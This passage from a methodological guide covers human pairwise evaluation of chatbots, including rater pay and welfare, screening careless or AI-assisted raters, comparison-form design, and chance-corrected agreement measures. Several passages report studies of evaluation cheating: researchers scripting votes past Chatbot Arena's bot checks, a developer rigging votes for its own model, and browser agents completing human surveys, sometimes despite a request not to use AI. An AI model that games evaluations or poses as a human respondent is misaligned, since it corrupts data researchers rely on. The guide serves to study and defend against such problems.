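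Some raters also depend on the money. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes turning to the platform in 2015, after an illness made it necessary to work from home, and relying on it as a full-time job. Amazon and its supporters have argued that the platform was never meant to provide full-time work, and others have suggested that workers chose to accept low pay. Kauffman replies that there was no meaningful choice. This is one former worker's account in an opinion piece, but it shows why researchers can't assume that people who dislike a task will leave.

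Harmlessness ratings may require people to read abuse or instructions for violence. Bai and colleagues warned workers about upsetting content and often invited them to stop and do helpfulness tasks instead. However, they gave the red-teaming work mainly to a larger group of occasional workers, who had less contact with the researchers than the regular workers did. A researcher who offers an alternative task should ensure that it is available and pays as well, since otherwise raters lose money by switching.

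Raters should also know what the researcher records about them. Xu and Malkin's consent form told participants that the survey would log their IP addresses, mouse movements, clicks and everything they typed. A university ethics board approved the study, and the researchers paid everyone, including people they suspected of using AI. OpenAI sent its contractors a satisfaction survey. The 19 who replied generally enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though some found it repetitive. The survey was voluntary and fewer than half replied, so the least satisfied contractors may not have answered.

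### Careless and dishonest votes

A few bad votes can change a ranking. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) ranked 64 models using about 55,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena and treated that ranking as correct. They then replaced some votes with random ones and ranked the models again.

| Model | Original rank | Rank with 10% random votes |
|---|---|---|
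| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 |

Mistral's model started three places above the larger Llama model and ended seven places below it. The three models together appeared in fewer than a tenth of the comparisons, and a model's rank is easier to change when it has few votes. Nobody knows how many real voters are careless, so the experiment shows the effect of 10 per cent being careless, but not whether that many are.

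Zhao and colleagues also considered a developer who cheats by recognising its own model's writing and always voting for it. Casting 10 per cent of the votes this way moved Mistral's model up seven places. In October 2024 the researchers sent 100 prompts to the live site with a script and voted on the responses, getting past its bot checks. They cast only tie votes, to avoid contaminating the data. At the time, the site also compared each user's voting pattern with past ones and limited votes per internet address, though a cheat can change addresses.

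On a paid project, screening out raters who often disagree with the others can remove careful people as well as careless ones. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge essay-like answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines, unlimited time and an interest in the subject, but their agreement, after correction for chance, still ranged from slightly below zero to 0.27, depending on which models and which quality they were judging.

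A rater's overall ranking of the models is a better sign of careful rating than their agreement with others on single pairs, since people who disagree about single pairs often agree about which model is better overall. Estimating that ranking requires many votes from each rater. Asking for a short written reason may also discourage careless voting, but it takes more time.

Timing can reveal some careless raters. In the trial batch run by Zhang and colleagues, one worker agreed unusually little with the others. This prompted the researchers to check the logs, where they found that the worker had scored summaries in less time than most people need to read the document. Removing the worker raised the group's alpha from 0.396 to 0.454. The short times were a much better reason to discard the ratings than the low agreement.

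### Raters who answer with AI

The claim that up to 46 per cent of crowdworkers use AI comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2023 they paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers to shorten medical research abstracts to about 100 words. They trained a detector on summaries written by people and by ChatGPT, then applied it to the workers' 46 summaries. The detector classified 21 of them (46 per cent) as AI-written when the cut-off was a 50 per cent probability, and 15 (33 per cent) when it was 98 per cent.

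The researchers chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, and they said it was unclear whether the result would extend to other tasks. Voting on a pair of responses is very different, because a dishonest rater can finish faster by clicking at random than by pasting both responses into a chatbot. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many votes come from AI.

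In Xu and Malkin's later survey, only 67 per cent of the participants flagged for AI use passed a multiple-choice check of whether they had understood a paragraph, compared with 91 per cent of the others. All the chatbots the researchers tried answered it correctly, so some of the flagged participants had probably used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. The flagged participants also took longer than the others, though the difference could be chance, so a minimum completion time would not reliably catch them.

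Xu and Malkin tried two ways to discourage AI use. On Prolific, they asked people to promise not to use it, and the share they flagged for using AI fell from 8 per cent to zero. With only 50 people in each group, the drop could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27 per cent of participants still seemed to have used AI, and 29 per cent gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. Xu and Malkin recommend asking for the promise, which takes almost no effort, and recording copying and pasting rather than blocking it.

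AI agents that can operate a web browser may be able to fill in a survey without any copying. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin tested three commercial agents on the survey. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude often completed the ordinary version but refused all 30 times when the survey included a request to answer without AI. Perplexity's agent completed that version seven times out of 30. When agents finished a survey that included a question about whether they were AI, they nearly always said they were. These were short tests with simple instructions, and newer agents, or agents told to lie, could produce quite different results.

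Detecting AI from written answers is becoming less dependable. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance when an agent imitated a whole respondent with a consistent persona. These agents still left behavioural traces, and combining several of them improved detection.

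A detector has even less evidence when raters only vote, because there is no writing to examine. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on judgments by people and by AI, together with features of the responses such as length and style. They measured it by F1, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses AI judgments or mistakes human ones for AI. On a dataset of pairwise comparisons, it scored 64 when given one judgment and 85 when given sixteen from the same source. In another test, the score fell from 73 to 58 when the judgments showed only which side was preferred, and not how strongly. A form that offers only A, B or tie therefore makes AI votes harder to detect. Judgments from larger models or from a mixture of models were also harder to distinguish from human ones.

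### Deciding what to remove

Another way to screen raters is to check whether their votes contain information that an AI judge could not have supplied. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, first have a language model label the same items. Suppose the model labels A as better in 40 pairs. Within that group, a rater's score depends on how much more often their votes match a colleague's on the same pair than on different pairs. A rater who copies the model votes for A in all 40, so the two match rates are equal and the rater scores zero. Careful raters score above zero because they vote for B in some of the 40, often in the same ones, having noticed the same fault.

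The method needs no correct answers, and the researchers found that it worked well against simple cheating, such as copying AI on some items or voting at random. It is less reliable if raters use a different model from the researcher's, or if they form an opinion and then adjust it to the AI's answer. An honest rater with unusual taste could also score near zero, so the score is better suited to flagging work for review than to deleting it.

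An honest rater can fail any of these checks, so the decision to exclude votes should be separate from the decision to pay. Prolific has detailed rules on when researchers may reject work. Xu and Malkin think these rules help protect participants but probably also lead researchers to report fewer cases of AI use. They ask researchers to publish the checks they used.

It is safest to fix the exclusion rules before looking at which model won, because a researcher who chooses them afterwards can change the result without meaning to. When a few people have cast most of the votes, excluding one of them can remove several per cent of the data, so the researcher should report the result with and without that person.

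## Designing the comparison form

The researcher decides what raters see, such as the models' names and the earlier conversation, and which answers they can give. Even a careful rater can only choose from the answers on the form, so these options have a large effect on the number of tie votes.

### Hiding the models' names

Researchers hide the models' names so that people don't vote for a brand. A model can still name itself in a response, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords such as "GPT" and "Anthropic" to filter out conversations that revealed a model or its maker. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people compare four models on four topics. The researchers reassigned labels such as "Model A" for each topic so that a good impression of "Model A" could not carry over to the next.

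Two experiments measured the effect of showing names, but they tested AI judges, so they are only indirect evidence about people. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude voted for its own text 47 per cent of the time without names and 60 per cent with them, while ChatGPT's votes for its own text fell from 50 to 45 per cent. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to the same 200 questions with and without names. With names hidden, they favoured their own model by an average of 1.24 places. Showing the names reduced this by only 0.09 of a place, so most of the bias must have come from the text itself.

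People who use one chatbot every day may also recognise its style. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the labels did not show which response had drawn on the participant's personal memories, but a mention of the participant's weekend would have revealed it. Hiding names is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort.

### Left and right

People seem to have a slight preference for the response on the right or the one they read last. Kirk and colleagues showed responses from four models side by side in random order, so each position should have won 25 per cent of the time. The rightmost won 28.6 per cent and the other three between 23 and 24 per cent each.

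*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. Most of the gap came from pairs in which one response was rated only "slightly better". The researchers could not tell whether raters favoured the second position or stronger models had appeared there more often. Placing the responses in random order, and recording the order each rater saw, would have settled this.

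If the right-hand response wins 55 per cent of the time when two models are equally good, a model that always appears on the right will look better than its rival. Showing each model on the right half the time brings both to 50 per cent. Position still influences individual votes, so the researcher should randomise the order separately for each rater. Otherwise, all five raters of a pair could see the same order, lean the same way and produce a majority label that reflects only the layout.

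A researcher can check whether position affects raters' choices by repeating some pairs with the sides swapped. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, did this with 10 per cent of its comparisons, and the human verdict stayed the same more than 90 per cent of the time on average.

### How much of the conversation to show

A response such as "Yes, but use cold water" makes no sense without the question before it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, showed raters up to 2,000 words of earlier conversation and asked them to judge only the final response. Both responses follow the same conversation, so the vote applies to the difference between those responses.

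Raters can instead judge whole conversations, which may reveal faults that a single response does not, such as self-contradiction. However, the conversations soon diverge, and a rater may prefer one because it happened to take a more interesting turn. Kirk and colleagues collected both kinds of judgment. Participants chose a favourite from four models' first responses, talked to all four for at least two minutes, and then ranked them. The models came out in the same order both times. The first response was therefore enough to rank the models in this study, although they were all fairly similar and a larger difference might take longer to emerge.

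On Chatbot Arena, visitors who could not choose after the first response could keep chatting until they preferred one model. This probably lowers the tie rate, because some visitors who would otherwise have voted for a tie continue until one model gives a worse response.

### How many raters should see each pair

If each rater independently picks the better response 70 per cent of the time, the majority will be right 78 per cent of the time with three raters and 84 per cent with five. An odd number of raters guarantees a majority only if there are two possible answers. With a tie option, five raters can split two, two and one, as they did on honesty in the wool jumper example.

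The two *HelpSteer* projects had three to five raters per pair. Chatbot Arena gets one vote on each conversation, because visitors write their own prompts. Several votes per pair are useful if the researcher needs a reliable label for each one, for instance to test an AI judge. For estimating a win rate, spreading the same number of votes over more prompts is better, since a model may do unusually well or badly on any one prompt. A sensible compromise is to have one rater for most pairs and several for a random sample, which is enough to measure agreement.

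### The answers a rater can choose

| Format | What a rater can express | What the data will lack | Likely effect on the tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice: A or B | Which response is better | Whether the difference was large, small or absent | Always zero; undecided raters pick a side |
| A, B or tie | A winner, or no difference | The size of the difference, and whether tied responses were good or bad | Varies with the rater and with how close the pairs are |
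| A, B, both good or both bad | A winner, or the quality of a tied pair | The size of the difference, and a clear answer for two mediocre responses | Probably a little higher than with one tie button, if both kinds count as ties |
| Five points, from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle | A winner and a rough margin, or no difference | Whether tied responses were good or bad | Probably lower than with A, B or tie, since "slightly better" attracts some undecided raters |
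| Six points, with no middle | A winner and a rough margin | Whether the rater saw any difference | Zero for single votes, though the average can still be even |

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues used the six-point scale, with an extra option for pairs in which neither response was valid. They left out a tie option to discourage raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences. Ties still appeared when the researchers averaged and rounded the votes. If two raters found A slightly better and one found B slightly better, the average rounded to zero, even though most raters preferred A. About 22 per cent of pairs ended up at zero, and the researchers left them out of training.

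A plain tie button doesn't show whether the responses were both good or both bad. Chatbot Arena's 2024 form had a separate "both are bad" option, so anyone who counts only its "tie" votes will understate the tie rate. Raters may also use a tie button differently from how the researcher expects. In *PARIKSHA*, people still picked a winner in 53 per cent of the pairs in which both responses contained invented information. That can be reasonable, since one invention may be worse than another.

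Raters also differ in how they use a graded scale. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters from Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, while raters from another company, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggested that the companies had trained their raters differently, or that Translated's prompts were easier and produced more similar responses. Neither explanation is fully convincing, because Scale AI's raters had been much less firm in the earlier *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset, and in the later one they gave firm verdicts even on coding prompts from the same source as Translated's.

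### Experiments with more than one format

Tie rates from two studies are weak evidence about their forms if the response pairs were different. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose "about the same" in 148 of 821 judgments (18 per cent). *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4 per cent across pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, with more ties between models of similar quality. The five-point form in the first study may have had more ties because of its wording, its pairs or its participants. Only an experiment that uses both formats on the same items can separate these explanations.

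Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had raters score each of two responses from one to five before comparing them. Raters still consistently preferred one response in 45.5 per cent of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so treating every such pair as a tie would count far too many ties.

The effect can be much larger with an AI judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored responses separately from 0 to 100 and gave both responses the same score in about 67 per cent of pairs. When it compared 7,000 pairs directly and could answer A, B or tie, it called only 3.9 per cent ties. Where the scores had tied but one response was known to be better, GPT-5 picked the better one in 78.5 per cent of direct comparisons.

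*A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) tested a tie button with simulated observers that chose "no preference" whenever the difference between two items fell below a threshold. Across 10,000 simulated experiments, the extra option made the results more precise but also made the items look more alike than they were. A suitable statistical model can correct for this, but the guide's software did not have one, so the guide advised its users against offering the option.

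*Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (Santhanam and Shaikh, 2019) compared four formats for rating chatbot replies, giving each to a different group of 40 Mechanical Turk workers. Agreement on coherence (measured from 0 to 1) was 0.77 when workers gave scores from one to six, 0.80 when they ranked the replies, and 0.92 when they scored them against a human reply set at 100. The human reply may have helped partly by giving everyone the same number to start from. However, readability and coherence scores were also closely correlated among workers who saw it (0.79, against 0.1 on the six-point scale), which defeats the purpose of asking about both.

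None of these experiments compared ratings of the same chatbot responses with and without a tie button, so the effects on the tie rate in the table above are informed guesses. A researcher who needs a firmer figure can try both forms in the trial batch.

### How a form can remove ties without seeming to

Bai and colleagues recorded how strongly workers preferred the response they chose. They discarded every comparison at the weakest level of preference and counted each of the rest as one vote for the chosen response. The finished dataset has no ties, although workers did not always see a clear difference. Some of the discarded comparisons would probably have been ties if the form had included a tie button.

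Discarding weak votes can also change the result. Suppose 100 raters compare two models:

| Strength of preference | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Above the weakest level | 30 | 20 |
| Weakest level | 15 | 35 |

Model A has 45 per cent of all votes, but 60 per cent once the weakest votes are dropped. This example is deliberately extreme. If the weak votes had split evenly, A's share would have risen only from 55 to 60 per cent, but dropping them would still have made the models look further apart than most raters thought they were.

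Discarding ties and weak preferences is reasonable for training, since a weak preference may be little better than a guess. But anyone who uses the remaining data to estimate how often people see no difference between responses will get zero. Researchers can prevent this by publishing the discarded votes, or at least how many there were. They should also say whether they measured agreement before or after discarding anything. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a chance-corrected measure of agreement was 0.49 for the raw votes and 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying votes and pairs with no clear winner.

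### Asking the same people again

The October 2026 study of chatbot memory, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, tested how stable graded votes are. After three days, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

| First answer | Chose the same side again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

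All 75 first answers had named a winner, so the 24 that changed were either reversals or moves to "about the same". The other 51 (68 per cent) picked the same side again. Random second answers, with "about the same" chosen at the overall rate of 18 per cent, would have matched the original side in only about 41 per cent of pairs. Even the slight preferences therefore probably contained some information.

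The difference between strong and slight preferences is what one would expect, but with so few votes it could easily be chance. The true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 77 per cent, or in a wider range if some of the ten participants were much more consistent than others.

The researchers responded by testing their preference model only on "much better" votes, which left 291 of the 821 judgments. Their reported accuracy of 72.8 per cent therefore applies to the clearest third of the data.

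These results support asking how much better a response is, but not treating the answers as precise measurements, for example by counting "much better" as exactly twice "slightly better". A researcher can give slight preferences less weight, or report results with and without them. People are also inconsistent within a single sitting. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated four conversations on sliders and also ranked them, and the two methods gave the same favourite only 68.8 per cent of the time.

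### Pairs or single ratings

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared pairwise and single-item rating using the same people and items. The study measured the aesthetic quality of Chinese paintings, not chatbot responses. Fifteen experts, five for each type of painting, scored 150 paintings from one to five on qualities such as composition and brush technique. After two days' rest, they compared pairs of the same paintings and answered A, B or tie.

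| | Pairwise comparisons | Single ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between experts' rankings (Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect) | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Chance-corrected agreement on each pair (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| Total working time | About 108 hours | About 7 hours |

To calculate kappa, the researchers converted the single ratings into wins and ties on the same pairs. The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them singly, though they had already seen every painting once by then, which may have helped. They also made many more comparisons than ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers repeated the analysis with equal numbers of judgments. A researcher with only seven hours of expert time, however, would have had to use single ratings or compare far fewer pairs.

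One expert never used the tie button, while another used it in 25.7 per cent of comparisons. Experts with higher tie rates tended to agree less with the group. If chatbot raters vary as much, replacing a few of them could change a study's tie rate even if the responses stayed the same. Researchers should therefore report each rater's tie rate as well as the average.

Comparisons have less of an advantage over single ratings when conversations are long. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) had students, crowdworkers and chatbot developers judge 30-turn conversations, both by rating them singly and by comparing them in pairs. Neither method clearly produced more agreement on individual conversations, and with single ratings, the measured differences between chatbots depended less on which group was judging. Two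 30-turn conversations are a lot to hold in mind at once, which may cancel out the benefit of seeing them together.

### A specimen form

This form is for a study of all three criteria. A researcher who needs only one criterion should leave out the questions about the others, since every question adds to the time and cost of rating.

| Part of the form | Reason |
|---|---|
| The conversation so far, followed by two possible final responses | The rater can understand the request, and both responses start from the same point |
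| Labels "Response A" and "Response B", in random order for each rater, with the order stored | Neither a model's name nor its position gives it a steady advantage |
| "Which response is more helpful?" Answers: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, B much better | Raters can report a small difference without calling it a tie, and the researcher can later test whether slight preferences matter |
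| "Which response is more honest?" The same five answers, plus "I can't tell" | A rater who can't check a claim doesn't have to guess or call the responses equal |
| "Which response is less harmful?" The same five answers | Asking for the better response on every question avoids a sudden reversal that raters might miss |
| After any "about the same": "Are both good, both bad, or in between?" | Two safe refusals and two sets of bomb instructions would otherwise look identical in the data |
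| "Overall, which response would you rather receive?" The same five answers | The researcher doesn't have to invent weights for the three criteria |
| "What was the main reason?" One sentence | The answer can reveal a misunderstanding or a careless vote |
| A submit button that stays inactive for a minimum time | The rater can't vote before having time to read; the trial batch shows how long that takes |
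| Later in the session, a few of the same pairs with the sides swapped | The researcher can measure consistency and position bias |

Two of the five raters in the wool jumper example rated the responses equally honest. On this form, a rater who noticed the chatbot's claim to own jumpers but thought it trivial could choose "A slightly better". A rater who was unsure about the cleaning advice could choose "I can't tell". A rater who missed the false claim would still choose "about the same", and would probably add that both were good.

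## Measuring agreement between raters

When several people judge the same pair of responses, a researcher can measure how often they give the same answer. Low agreement may come from vague instructions, careless raters or pairs with no clear winner. Researchers can measure agreement in several ways, and when most votes are ties, two accepted measures can give nearly opposite results for the same votes.

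### Raw agreement

Raw agreement is the share of judgments on which two raters give the same answer. If they match on 70 of 100 pairs, it is 0.70. The form shows the responses in random order, so the researcher first has to convert "left" and "right" into votes for a particular response.

With more than two raters, raw agreement is the share of all possible pairs of raters who cast the same vote. Five raters form ten pairs. In the wool jumper example, three of the five voted for A on helpfulness, so three of the ten pairs agree and raw agreement is 30 per cent. On honesty it is 20 per cent and on harmlessness 100 per cent. Votes can have a majority label despite low raw agreement, as they did on helpfulness. A study's raw agreement is the average over all its pairs of responses.

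Raters also agree by luck. Two people who each toss a coin to choose between A and B will match about half the time. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) write in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* that almost all experts consider raw agreement flawed because it includes lucky matches, but that they disagree about how to estimate and remove them.

### The measures that correct for chance

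Most chance-corrected measures have the same form:

corrected agreement = (raw agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If raters match on 80 per cent of pairs and would match on 50 per cent by chance, they have gained 30 of the 50 percentage points available above chance, for a score of 0.60. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means raters agreed only as often as expected by chance, and a negative score means they agreed less often than that. The measures differ mainly in how they define the agreement expected by chance.

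Cohen introduced kappa for two raters in *A coefficient of agreement for nominal scales* (1960). Kappa's expected agreement is the chance that both raters would cast the same vote if each voted at random but kept their own shares of A, B and tie votes. To calculate it, the researcher multiplies the first rater's share of A votes by the second's, does the same for B votes and ties, and adds the results.

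Fleiss extended a similar measure to any number of raters in *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters* (1971). To estimate chance agreement for Fleiss' kappa, the researcher pools all the votes, squares each answer's overall share and adds the squares. Every pair of responses needs the same number of votes, but the votes can come from different people, which suits crowdwork.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

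alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and disagree on four, so observed disagreement is 0.40. Their 20 labels include fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two labels drawn at random from those 20 would differ 44 per cent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.44, or about 0.10. Alpha is this low because the observers agreed on 60 per cent of the items, only slightly more than the 56 per cent expected by chance.

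Alpha also works when votes are missing. The researcher uses the votes available and drops any pair with only one vote. For ordered answers, a larger difference counts as a worse disagreement. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers rated twelve items, with seven ratings missing. Alpha was 0.743 when any two different answers counted as equally far apart, 0.815 when the answers were treated as ranks, and 0.849 when they were treated as evenly spaced numbers. A researcher who reports alpha should therefore say which version they used.

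Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed AC1, which rests on a different idea of luck. Gwet supposes that raters who know the answer give it and the rest guess, so two raters can agree by luck only if at least one of them is guessing. Nobody can see which votes were guesses, so Gwet estimates their number from how evenly the votes are spread. Frequent guessing would spread them out, so if nearly all the votes are the same, the formula counts few of them as guesses. For each answer, the researcher multiplies its share of all votes by the share that went to other answers, then combines the results:

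expected agreement = (sum of share × (1 − share) over all answers) / (number of answers − 1)

Weighted measures give partial credit for near misses. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, added this to kappa, and Gwet's AC2 does the same for AC1. The researcher gives every combination of two answers a weight between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a match, 0.5 for a tie against a winner, and 0 for A against B. These weights are used in calculating both observed and expected agreement. For AC2,

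expected agreement = (total of all weights × sum of share × (1 − share)) / (number of answers × (number of answers − 1))

With three answers there are nine combinations, and their weights in this example add up to 5. If only exact matches earn credit, the weights add up to 3 and AC2 equals AC1.

| Measure | Number of raters | Missing votes | Ordered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two or more | Uses the votes available | Ignores the order |
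| Cohen's kappa | Two | Uses only pairs that both judged | Only in the weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | Needs equal numbers of votes per pair | Ignores the order |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Allowed | Allowed |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Allowed in later versions | Ignores the order |
| Gwet's AC2 | Two or more | Allowed in later versions | Allowed |

The answers A, tie and B have a natural order, with the tie in the middle, but "I can't tell" doesn't fit in that order. The simplest approach for a weighted agreement measure is to treat "I can't tell" answers as missing and report how many there were.

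### When nearly every vote is a tie

Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs for harmlessness, where ties are often very common because most prompts are innocent.

| | Second rater: tie | Second rater: A |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: tie | 90 | 5 |
| First rater: A | 5 | 0 |

The raters match on 90 pairs, so raw agreement is 0.90. Each of them votes for a tie 95 times, for A five times and never for B. For Cohen's kappa,

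expected agreement = (0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.905

kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

For AC1, with three possible answers,

expected agreement = ((0.95 × 0.05) + (0.05 × 0.95) + 0) / 2 = 0.0475

AC1 = (0.90 − 0.0475) / (1 − 0.0475) = 0.895, or about 0.90

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are also about −0.05. By these measures, the raters agreed slightly less than expected by chance, while AC1 shows nearly perfect agreement.

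The next table shows what happens if the raters still disagree on ten pairs but sometimes both vote for A.

| Both vote tie | Both vote A | Only one votes A | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Kappa rises from below zero to 0.80 as the votes go from mostly ties to evenly divided, although the number of disagreements stays at ten. Kappa compares the observed disagreements with the number expected by chance. Ten is more than chance would produce when most votes are ties, but only a fifth of what chance would produce when the votes are evenly divided.

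### The dispute over which measure to trust

Gwet considers it a defect that kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters classify 125 people as having or lacking some trait and agree on 118 (94 per cent), but the two-rater form of Fleiss' kappa is −0.03. Gwet argues that the usual measures treat every vote as if it could have been luck, when most were probably deliberate judgments.

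To test this, Gwet simulated raters choosing between two answers, one of which was correct for 95 per cent of items. The raters knew the right answer most of the time and otherwise guessed, picking either answer with equal probability. When each rater guessed 5 per cent of the time, Cohen's kappa fell short of the true reliability by 32 to 39 per cent, depending on the number of items, while AC1 fell short by less than 1 per cent. These results depend heavily on the design of the simulation, which gave AC1 an advantage because AC1 was derived from the same assumptions about how raters answer.

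Real raters may guess differently. Suppose two raters read nothing and, for each pair of responses, each rolls a twenty-sided die, voting for A on a 1 and for a tie otherwise. They should match on 90.5 per cent of pairs, with a kappa of about 0 and an AC1 of about 0.90, which is as high as the AC1 for the raters in the example. Gwet acknowledges that random votes may not be evenly divided, and a worker paid by the task has a good reason to keep clicking the same button.

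Krippendorff's definition of alpha supports this objection. Alpha is 0 when observers cannot tell the items apart, or when they draw their answers at random from the overall mix, and he describes this as an absence of reliability. A rater who always votes for a tie gives no information about which pairs differ, even if other raters do the same.

The better measure depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the raters read the responses, 90 joint ties are good evidence that most of these pairs hardly differ in harmlessness, which kappa doesn't reflect. But the votes are useless for finding the more harmful response in the pairs that do differ, because the raters never both voted for A on the same pair, and AC1 doesn't reveal this problem. A researcher with many ties should report both measures and the table of votes, and should include some pairs in which one response is known to be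 harmful. If raters also call those pairs ties, their high agreement on the rest is very weak evidence that the other responses are equally harmless.

Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, suggests that researchers keep using kappa partly because common statistical software has lacked the alternatives. Kappa's popularity is therefore not a good reason to rely on it alone.

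### Where "moderate" and "substantial" come from

Published studies often describe their kappa with a verbal label. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, teaching notes from the University of York, gives two versions of these labels, one by Landis and Koch (1977) and one that Altman (1991) adapted from it.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | No separate label |
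| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good |

Landis and Koch called their divisions arbitrary and meant them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists had diagnosed patients with multiple sclerosis. The York notes add that what counts as good agreement depends on what the ratings are for. A kappa of 0.40 may be enough to compare two models over thousands of votes, but not to decide whether a particular response is safe.

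Researchers disagree about whether to use these labels for AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which studied diagnoses of personality disorders, applied them to both measures. For one disorder, a pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the same labels for both, since values of AC1 and kappa are not comparable. That advice seems right, because the same 100 pairs in the harmlessness example would show "poor" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. It is better to give the number and name the measure without adding a label.

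### A tie against a winner is not a reversal

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs of responses and never pick opposite winners. One votes for a tie on 10 pairs, and the other votes for a tie on those 10 and on 30 more. They pick the same winner on the remaining 60, so raw agreement is 70 per cent.

Another two raters also have raw agreement of 70 per cent. They both vote for a tie on the same 10 pairs, name the same winner on 60 and name opposite winners on the other 30. In the table below, A and B win equally often, and the weighted measures give half credit when one rater votes for a tie and the other names a winner.

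| | Raters who never contradict each other | Raters who sometimes do |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 70% | 70% |
| Tie against a winner | 30% | 0% |
| Opposite winners | 0% | 30% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| AC1 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| AC2 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

Raw agreement is the same for these two teams, and kappa is nearly the same. AC1 is slightly higher for the team whose raters contradict each other, because the other team's extra ties spread its votes more evenly over the three answers, and Gwet's formula then assumes more agreement by chance. The weighted measures are clearly higher for the team that never disagrees about the winner.

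The two kinds of disagreement also need different remedies. The raters in the first team seem to share a preference but disagree about how large a difference must be to count. An instruction about small differences, or a "slightly better" option, might help them agree. A reversal may mean that one rater misread the responses or that the two want different things from a chatbot, and a clearer rule about ties wouldn't help in either case.

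Weighted measures still depend on which weights the researcher chooses. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, then when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner, they get three-quarters of the credit instead of half, and the first team's weighted kappa rises from 0.69 to 0.80. No statistical rule determines how bad such a disagreement is, so the researcher should publish the first three rows of the table, which need no weights, alongside any single score.

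The reversal rate can also mislead on its own, because raters who always vote for a tie never contradict anyone. It helps to also report how often raters chose opposite winners when both named a winner. This happened in none of 60 such pairs for the first team and 30 of 90 for the second.

### Harm ratings for eight models

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports three measures of agreement side by side. The researchers, who work for the data company Appen, had people write 726 prompts designed to draw harmful responses from chatbots that accept both text and images. They sent the prompts to four models and later to four newer ones from the same developers. Annotators who didn't know which model had produced a response rated its harmfulness from one ("not at all harmful") to five ("extremely harmful"). Seventeen annotators in the first phase and 12 in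 the second gave a total of 82,256 ratings. One answer dominates these single-response scores, a problem they share with votes on pairs.

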